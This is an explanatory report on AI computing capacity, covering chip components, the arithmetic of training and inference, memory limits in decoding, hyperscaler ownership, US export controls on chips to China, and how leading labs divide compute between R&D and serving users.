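# Training, inference and the supply of AI chips: is computing capacity a bottleneck for AI?

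## What do training and inference each ask of AI chips?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic of AI models very fast. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres and use them for training and inference. In training, the chips adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it does its task well. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, such as the answer to a user's question. Both draw on the same stock of computing capacity, or "compute". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that leaders at most major AI companies have said they want more chips than they can get. Whether that shortfall holds AI back depends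 partly on what training and inference each need from a chip, because they strain different parts of it.

### The chip and its units

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) divides an AI chip into three main components. The processor, or logic die, does the multiplying and adding, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it in stacks, holds the model's parameters and feeds them to the processor quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does this too, using a process called CoWoS, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two.

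The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. For its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

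Companies often state their capacity in gigawatts of electric power instead. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, but servers, networking and cooling also need power, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice what its chips do. A gigawatt figure may cover only the computing equipment or the entire site. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the figure for the site is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times the figure for the computing equipment. The number of H100e per gigawatt also changes as chips improve. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts those fleets at 103,000 and 1.7 million H100e. That is nearly 2,000 watts per H100e in 2023 and about 1,100 in 2025, so a gigawatt supplied far more computing in 2025.

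### One fleet, three uses

"Training" is a loose term. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separate the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, from the earlier experiments at various scales, generation of artificial training data, and unreleased models. A developer's R&D compute includes all of this work. The three main uses of a developer's chips are therefore experiments, final runs and inference.

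A developer can often move chips among them, because all three consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. GPUs and TPUs are popular for both training and inference. Ma and Patterson (2026) pointed out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that, as of January 2026, no one had designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models; the inference versions were scaled-down training systems. So a developer can, in principle, use the same chips to serve customers during the day and run experiments at night.

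### Counting the arithmetic

Two rules of thumb give the amount of calculation. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly a short word. To process one token, the chips multiply by each parameter once and add the result once, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a second pass. The chips compare the model's prediction with the real next token, then work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

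- training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP
- inference ≈ 2 × N FLOP per token

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI set out this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Researchers still use it, as in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size. Many current models are "mixture of experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, so N should count only the active parameters, as it does in the carbon estimates of *Hugging Carbon* (2026).

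Training a hypothetical model with 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. (Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters in all, has the same number of active parameters.) Running the model takes 64 billion FLOP per token, so inference will have used as much computation as training after 45 trillion tokens. Under these rules, inference matches the final training run once a model of any size has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Google said in 2026 that it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms. That rate passes 45 trillion in about ten and a half hours, though it covers many models and probably includes input tokens.

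Both rules leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, ignored it because it typically took less than 10% of the total computation. But attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues say it can be ignored when the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's internal width. For a width of 8,000, that means well under 96,000 tokens, and AI agents working on software can exceed that. More importantly, both rules count operations but don't measure how long a chip takes to perform them.

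### Why training needs chips that work in step

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training on a closely related chip achieves 15% to 35% of the peak. At 25%, the hypothetical run above would take about 370 years on one H100 and about two weeks on 10,000.

Each of the 10,000 chips handles its own share of the text or its own slice of the model, and at every step the chips have to exchange corrections so that they all continue with the same parameters. A slow link or a failed chip can hold up the rest. Training clusters therefore need networks that carry a lot of data at once. It also helps to have the chips in one place, which is one reason for the race to build large sites. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

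Inference also takes more than one chip when the model is big. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, while Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory. But because users' requests are independent of each other, a rack of chips that holds a full copy of the model can serve its own users without exchanging data with other racks. An operator can therefore spread inference over many sites, including ones too small for a large training run. Ma and Patterson note that training takes weeks while a user expects a response within seconds, and that the chips serving that user exchange small, frequent messages, so delay matters more than the volume of data.

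### Prefill and decode

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store intermediate results for every token in a "key-value cache" to avoid recomputing them. In decode, they generate the output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

The difference matters because a chip has to fetch parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. In prefill it fetches a parameter once and applies it to thousands of input tokens. In decode it fetches the same parameter and applies it to a single token per user, then has to fetch it again for the next. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate of how many tokens the world's chips could serve, includes a worked case: Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For 100 such requests at once,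 its formulas give these times:

| Stage | Time for the arithmetic | Time to move data to and from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill (8,000 tokens per request) | 100 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Decode (1,000 tokens per request) | at most 50 milliseconds | 918 milliseconds |

The two kinds of work can overlap, so the longer time in each row is roughly the time the stage takes. Arithmetic limits prefill and memory speed limits decode. The output is an eighth as long as the input but takes nine times as long to process, even though the 2N rule assigns the same amount of arithmetic to every token. These figures assume that chips run at their peak speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs, the systems reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and only 30% of their peak memory speed.

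Operators can narrow the gap mainly by batching, which means serving many users together so that each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. They can also start the next batch's prefill on the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. In Epoch AI's case, these two methods together make arithmetic the limit at about 870 simultaneous users per rack. Batching has limits because each user has a separate key-value cache, and reading those caches remains a memory problem at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Prefill is usually limited by arithmetic, but in the simulations for *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised inference chips, it became more sensitive to memory speed when the input was very short, around 64 tokens, or very long.

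Chip design has tended to widen the mismatch. For example, Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Some newer systems, such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, reported in September 2025, run the arithmetic-heavy stage and the memory-heavy stage on separate sets of GPUs. If that practice spreads, chips will become somewhat less interchangeable.

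H100e is therefore a better measure for training than for inference, because it counts only peak arithmetic. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Using this index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents' workloads had grown nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. A forecast of inference capacity based on H100e alone would have missed much of that growth.

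### Where training turns into inference

Until a few years ago, developers could treat training and inference as separate workloads. That changed with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a batch of problems, often several times each, and a checker scores the attempts. The chips then adjust the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely, and the updated model tries the next batch. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, done with the same software that serves customers.

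Generating attempts takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning. In a small test reported in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that generation took 49% of the time in each training step, and 58% when the model wrote longer reasoning. Earlier measurements that they collected range from about 70% to over 90%. All these figures come from set-ups in which the update waits for every attempt to finish, so a few very long attempts can leave most of the chips idle. Overlapping the stages reduces this waste. Even so, the shares are much higher than the counting rules suggest: generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so generation should be about a quarter of the work if the developer trains once on each token. Slow decoding accounts for much of the difference. *SortedRL*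 (2026), which presents a method for scheduling such training, also names HBM bandwidth as the main limit on generation.

The label "R&D compute" thus describes the chips' purpose and gives little information about the work they are doing. If a company puts half its fleet into R&D, many of those chips may be decoding tokens, and they need fast memory just as much as the chips that serve users. Reasoning models also raise demand on the serving side, because they generate many tokens of working before starting the answer.

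### Binding constraints and strategic bottlenecks

Economists call a limit a binding constraint when relaxing it would increase output. In the decode row of the table, memory speed is the binding constraint because doubling it would halve the 918 milliseconds, while doubling the rack's arithmetic speed would leave them unchanged. The same test applies to a whole industry. Chipmakers probably would have shipped more chips in late 2025 if they had had more HBM, since Epoch AI describes HBM as perhaps the most binding constraint on production at that time.

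The term "strategic bottleneck" is narrower and means a binding constraint that is hard to substitute for, slow to expand and controlled by few parties. A sole supplier with spare capacity does not qualify, nor does a shortage that many firms could relieve within months. Packaging is harder to classify. It limited chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and TSMC controlled it, but TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025 and the constraint eased.

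Whether computing capacity is a bottleneck also depends on whose output is in question. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A company in that position can be short of chips and still get more by outbidding others, though this adds nothing to the world's supply. A country can be short while chips are on sale elsewhere, as China has been under American export controls. Relief has to come from more production or more efficient use only when the whole industry is short. The answer also depends on the period. Over the next month a developer has roughly the chips already in its racks, but over five years manufacturers can build new factories, so this year's limit may no longer apply by then.

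## Why do companies and governments treat chip capacity as a strategic resource?

AI companies sign long contracts for chips, and governments decide which countries may buy them, for much the same reasons. More compute has led to better models and more sales. Owners can withhold chips, officials can count them, and only a handful of firms can make them. New capacity takes years to build, so those who already have chips have an advantage that rivals can't quickly match.

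### From scaling laws to chip policy

Much of the confidence in compute goes back to the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that also set out the counting rules for training. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each model's loss, a score of how badly it predicts the next token. When they added compute and divided it well between model size and training, the loss fell along a regular curve:

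- loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The curve stayed smooth over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate how much a larger training run would reduce the loss before paying for it. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained later that year, could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and smaller models were much worse at this. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that the gain from compute also depended on knowing how to use it. They trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it over four times as much text, and it performed better.

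The link to sales is more direct, since a company can't sell more tokens than its chips can generate. But companies with more money can also buy more chips. Epoch AI attributes the fast growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to their growing revenue and funding, and reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Because compute and sales have grown together, we can't tell from the trend alone how much of the growth in sales came from having more chips.

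In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) explained why chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone who obtains a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can easily copy it, whereas a chip is a physical object that can't run one company's job while it is running another's. Large clusters draw enough electricity for outsiders to notice them, and their capacity is easy to measure and report. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the making of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. They also described the supply chain as highly inelastic, meaning that output rises little when prices do. Sastry and colleagues concluded that these properties let governments see who is developing advanced AI, enforce rules against reckless or malicious uses, and influence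 which systems get built, when and by whom.

### Owners and tenants

A few very large cloud and data-centre companies, known as hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total. Nearly 4 million of that came from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or about 1 million H100e.

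The companies that develop the leading models are often not the owners. Epoch AI's estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025 have wide ranges, because few of them disclose their capacity:

| Developer | Compute in use, millions of H100e (90% range) | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent, Google |
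| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Its parent, Meta, which also rents some |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Its parent, SpaceX |

OpenAI, which owns very few chips, was using more compute than all Chinese companies together owned. Google DeepMind was using only about a third of Google's capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that Google rents much of the rest to other firms or uses it for products such as search and advertising.

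Renting computing capacity spares a young company the cost of building data centres, but the supplier is often a competitor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have internal divisions working on large models. Anthropic's Claude, for example, competes with Google's Gemini, but some of Claude runs on Google's chips. When capacity is short, Google has to decide whether the next batch of TPUs goes to its own researchers or to Anthropic.

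Contracts limit how much leverage a cloud company has over the AI developers that rent its chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term agreements, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years. A cloud company therefore has the most leverage when a developer wants to expand or renew. It also has reasons to treat the developer well, because it earns rent whether or not its own models succeed, and the big cloud companies also sell access to the models of developers that rent from them. But the companies have published few of their contract terms, so outsiders can't tell how well these agreements would hold up in a serious dispute.

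AI labs that rent computing capacity protect themselves by using several providers, as both OpenAI and Anthropic do. They can also buy chips. Epoch AI reports that both companies are interested in owning compute and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. Owning TPUs would stop Google from reclaiming them at the end of a lease, but Anthropic would still depend on Google for the next generation. Large technology companies also depend on one another for some capacity. Google rents from SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, and Meta has signed deals to rent from Google.

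So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing capacity faster than the world's total stock of chips has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years, as the top labs use much more of the total. A lab that rents chips would then find it harder to go elsewhere if its cloud provider refused to expand.

### How American export controls work

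Governments can also decide who may buy chips. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists chips above certain levels of performance, and exporters need a licence to send a listed chip to certain countries or customers. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy, such as a "presumption of denial", which means it will normally refuse, or "case-by-case" review, which leaves the outcome open. The foreign direct product rule extends the requirements to chips made abroad with American technology, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

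The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

In guidance of May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences, wherever they operate (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned in a third country. BIS gave this as the reason for a new rule on remote access (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

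That rule took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the details. The rule requires a licence for the chips, not for the rental service itself. An exporter needs one if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s at 16,000 each, far fewer than in the fleets in the table. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips among linked sites. A later change of use can also trigger the requirement.

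Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that they might be diverted, but exempts qualifying American companies there. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

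### The H200 and the condition on American supply

While closing the rental route, Washington had eased limits on some direct sales. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has faster memory, falls below the rule's limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

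An applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

- the export will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips;
- production for China will not divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be at most half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave the country.

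The conditions on delay and diversion treat manufacturing capacity as something one country gains at another's expense. That is right when a component shortage limits production. If factories have spare capacity, Nvidia can supply China without taking anything from an American buyer. Regulators would therefore need to know which components are short. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* offers data for this purpose, converting chip sales into the wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they consumed. But the diversion clause mentions only foundry capacity, even though Epoch AI thought HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Under these conditions, a Chinese order that used up scarce memory would matter mainly if it delayed an American one.

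Under the new policy, BIS approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to licence records that a House committee released in November 2026 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million. The approvals took six months (CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). If all the approved chips had been H200s and had arrived, they would have nearly doubled the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Far fewer seem to have arrived, partly because of China's own restrictions.

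Congress has meanwhile moved to write stricter limits into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence policy bill on December 8, 2026. The House's final version contains three measures on chips. On December 9, The Business Times expected Congress to pass them within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act aims to block sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successors to the H200. *美国加强芯片出口管制 Nvidia面临新挑战* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, describes the other two. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism for detecting diversion, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to do the same.

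The Overwatch Act would also let Congress review some licences, as it has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, makes that comparison in the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The comparison holds only in part, because a missile has one main use, whereas the same H200 can be used for a shopping assistant or for military planning. A ban on chips would therefore harm civilian users more than a ban on missiles, but a promise of purely civilian use is also harder to check.

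### China's import limits and sovereign compute

China has limited imports of chips that Washington agreed to sell. In August 2026 Beijing approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Most of the H200s that Washington allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Reuters reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Nvidia then said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, without explaining why.

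Those 600,000 chips equal more than half of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, and Chinese demand for compute was growing. Refusing them makes sense only if the Chinese government puts a high value on independence from American suppliers. The US government can withdraw an export licence, and every H200 that a Chinese company buys is an order that a domestic chipmaker such as Huawei doesn't get. The Chinese government appears to have accepted a worse shortage in the hope of a more secure supply later.

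Countries without a large chip industry have fewer options. Some have started "sovereign compute" programmes, which put AI chips on national territory and under national control. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each contains a processor comparable to an H100, so the machine has about 0.3% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of that year. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a larger plan, a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

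Such sites give researchers and public bodies capacity that a foreign cloud company can't take away. They don't make a country self-sufficient, because nearly all the leading chips still come from foreign designers and factories. American rules can also change fast. The November rule's new licence requirement took effect for five countries on the day it was published.

### Objections to the argument

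Unlike oil, which a country can store and draw on if it loses access to new supplies, chips lose value as faster and more efficient ones appear. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2023 would have been only 6% of its fleet two years later. A stockpile of chips is therefore a poor long-term asset, and controlling the supply of new chips matters more. Rapid ageing also gives more power to whoever controls production, because a country that loses access to new chips falls further behind each year, even if every chip it owns keeps working.

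Efficiency gains are harder to restrict than chips. After DeepMind published the Chinchilla results, any developer could train a better model on the same hardware. As such methods spread, a rival needs fewer chips to reach a given level of performance. The leader can apply the same methods to more chips, which keeps it ahead if buyers pay mostly for the best available model. But if a certain level of performance is good enough for most work, the leader's advantage shrinks every time someone publishes a better method.

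Export controls may also help the industries they are supposed to hold back. According to an analysis on the national security site Lawfare, the Trump administration's theory was that America gains more by selling chips to China than by leaving the market to Chinese manufacturers. Some evidence supports the concern. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, after tighter controls on Nvidia's H20 chip interrupted official exports. But China's share of the world's compute still fell, so up to the end of 2025 Huawei had replaced Nvidia's sales without closing the gap. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity, which would narrow the gap somewhat, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes near the millions of chips needed to close it.

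Beijing's handling of the H200 also counts against the theory, since it kept favouring domestic chips after Washington relaxed its rules. Supporters of open trade can answer that Beijing had already learned from years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. If so, it is too late for looser rules to restore that reliance, and stricter rules may do less further damage to it. The evidence so far fits both readings.

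Chips can be commercially important without determining which company leads in AI. Amazon and Microsoft own far more compute than they use for their own models, and Epoch AI judges their internal labs to be much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. SpaceX built up a large fleet of chips, then rented part of it to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own lab. Chinese developers have made globally competitive models with far fewer chips. A lab also needs researchers, data and customers, and a company with spare chips may earn more by renting them to a lab that has all three than by using them itself. A government can still have good reason to secure chips if its companies couldn't compete without them, even if having them wouldn't put those companies in the lead.

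## How much of today's capacity goes to training, to research and to inference?

No one publishes a full count of how the world's AI chips are used. The best evidence comes from the accounts of a few developers, where R&D takes about half of the compute or more. OpenAI's compute was split almost evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on R&D in the first half of 2026. Some market researchers report that inference already takes most of the world's capacity. Both findings can be right, because the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute and the market researchers count different things.

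### What developers spend

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports on documents that the company had shared with investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. It combined research with training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them, which gives $5 billion for R&D and about $2 billion for inference. The documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. But the inference figure is plausible, since it implies a margin of about 50% on OpenAI's revenue of $3.7 billion.

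In 2025 OpenAI's bill for cloud computing rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the 2025 bill, $8 billion, went to R&D. R&D spending therefore grew by about 60%, while spending on inference, which serves OpenAI's users, more than quadrupled.

Anthropic's figures for 2025 are less certain. Epoch AI relied on a report in The Information that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training its models and had a gross margin of 40%, meaning that 40% of revenue was left after the direct costs of serving customers. With revenue of $4.5 billion, those costs came to $2.7 billion, which Epoch AI treated as spending on inference compute. It calls the result somewhat speculative because second-hand reports don't always make clear what a company includes in each category.

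A better source appeared in October 2026, when Anthropic published its S-1, the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that money went to R&D, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

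Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute budget in those six months, or under $3 billion, while revenue was $16.3 billion. Each dollar of serving compute brought in more than $5, compared with about $1.70 in 2025. This explains how serving customers could take a smaller share of the compute budget while sales grew 14-fold from the first half of one year to the first half of the next. Part of the change may come from the accounting, since the 2025 figure is based on a gross margin that may include costs other than chips.

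The split may also have changed since June. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Anthropic blamed a fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. The quarterly total isn't divided by use, so it's unclear whether that capacity went to customers or to researchers.

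Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and published similar accounts. The table gives compute spending for all four companies:

| Developer and period | R&D | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
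| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third of $8.9 billion | more than half |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai's share is so high largely because it sold little. Its revenue in those six months was $27 million, about a seventh of what it spent on R&D compute. A developer has to build a model before it can sell access, so a young company's accounts will tend to resemble a research laboratory's, even if it hopes to become mainly a service.

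### Final training runs

Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in R&D compute went to the final training runs of the models it released. OpenAI didn't disclose the figure, so Epoch worked it out model by model. For GPT-4.5, it had evidence about the chips and the length of the run, and assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the R&D compute bill.

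For other models, Epoch AI began with an estimate of the arithmetic and converted it into money. Denain and Wu used the same method for MiniMax and Z.ai:

- cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Training the hypothetical model with 32 billion active parameters from the discussion of training arithmetic would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 25% utilisation, that is about 3.2 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6.5 million at $2 per chip-hour.

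Companies pay for a model's R&D months before they release the model, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending over a year with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later. They found that final training runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. That figure is probably too low, because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what worked for the leaders, which would raise the share that goes to final runs. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu concluded that three companies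 are too few to settle the question.

These are shares of spending. Final training runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because developers try hard to keep chips busy during them. Chips used for experiments sit idle more often while researchers fix failed jobs or wait between runs.

About 7% of OpenAI's 2024 compute budget went to final training runs, 26% to inference and the remaining two thirds to other R&D. A forecast that counted only the training of released models and the tokens served to users would have missed most of the company's demand for chips.

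### The leading labs' share of the world's chips

Company accounts cover only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading American labs at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, which leaves about 16 million H100e in operation. On that assumption, the five labs used about 38% of the compute in operation.

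Epoch AI concludes that the five labs together "probably" used less than half. A delay of two quarters would cut the world total to about 12 million and raise the labs' share to around half. But it would also lower the estimates for the labs at Google and Meta, which are based on the chips their parent companies own. If all five labs were at the top of their ranges, they would have 8.8 million H100e, or 55% of 16 million. That is unlikely, since all five estimates would have to be too low.

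The estimate for OpenAI is the most solid because the company disclosed how much electric power its chips could draw. When Epoch AI worked from OpenAI's cloud bill instead, it got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may be biased about a rival, so Epoch AI allowed for a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. By the memo's figure, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, although its reported cloud bill in 2025 was only 42% as large. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many of Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips.

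The estimate for Google DeepMind has the widest range. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, including the chips it rents out and the Gemini models it sells to businesses. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If both estimates were right, only about 6% of Google's compute would be left to run Gemini for all its users. That seems too little, so either DeepMind has more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate or its training takes less than SemiAnalysis thought.

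### What the other chips do

Much of the remaining compute runs recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see online. Meta trains large recommender models on thousands of GPUs and credits AI recommendations for much of the recent growth in the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram. Two analysts guessed on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is that recommenders and other uses outside Meta's AI lab took 48% of the company's running chips, or about 0.8 million H100e. A similar calculation for Google gives about 0.7 million H100e for internal work outside DeepMind. Together, these uses at Meta and Google would take about a tenth of the world's operating compute.

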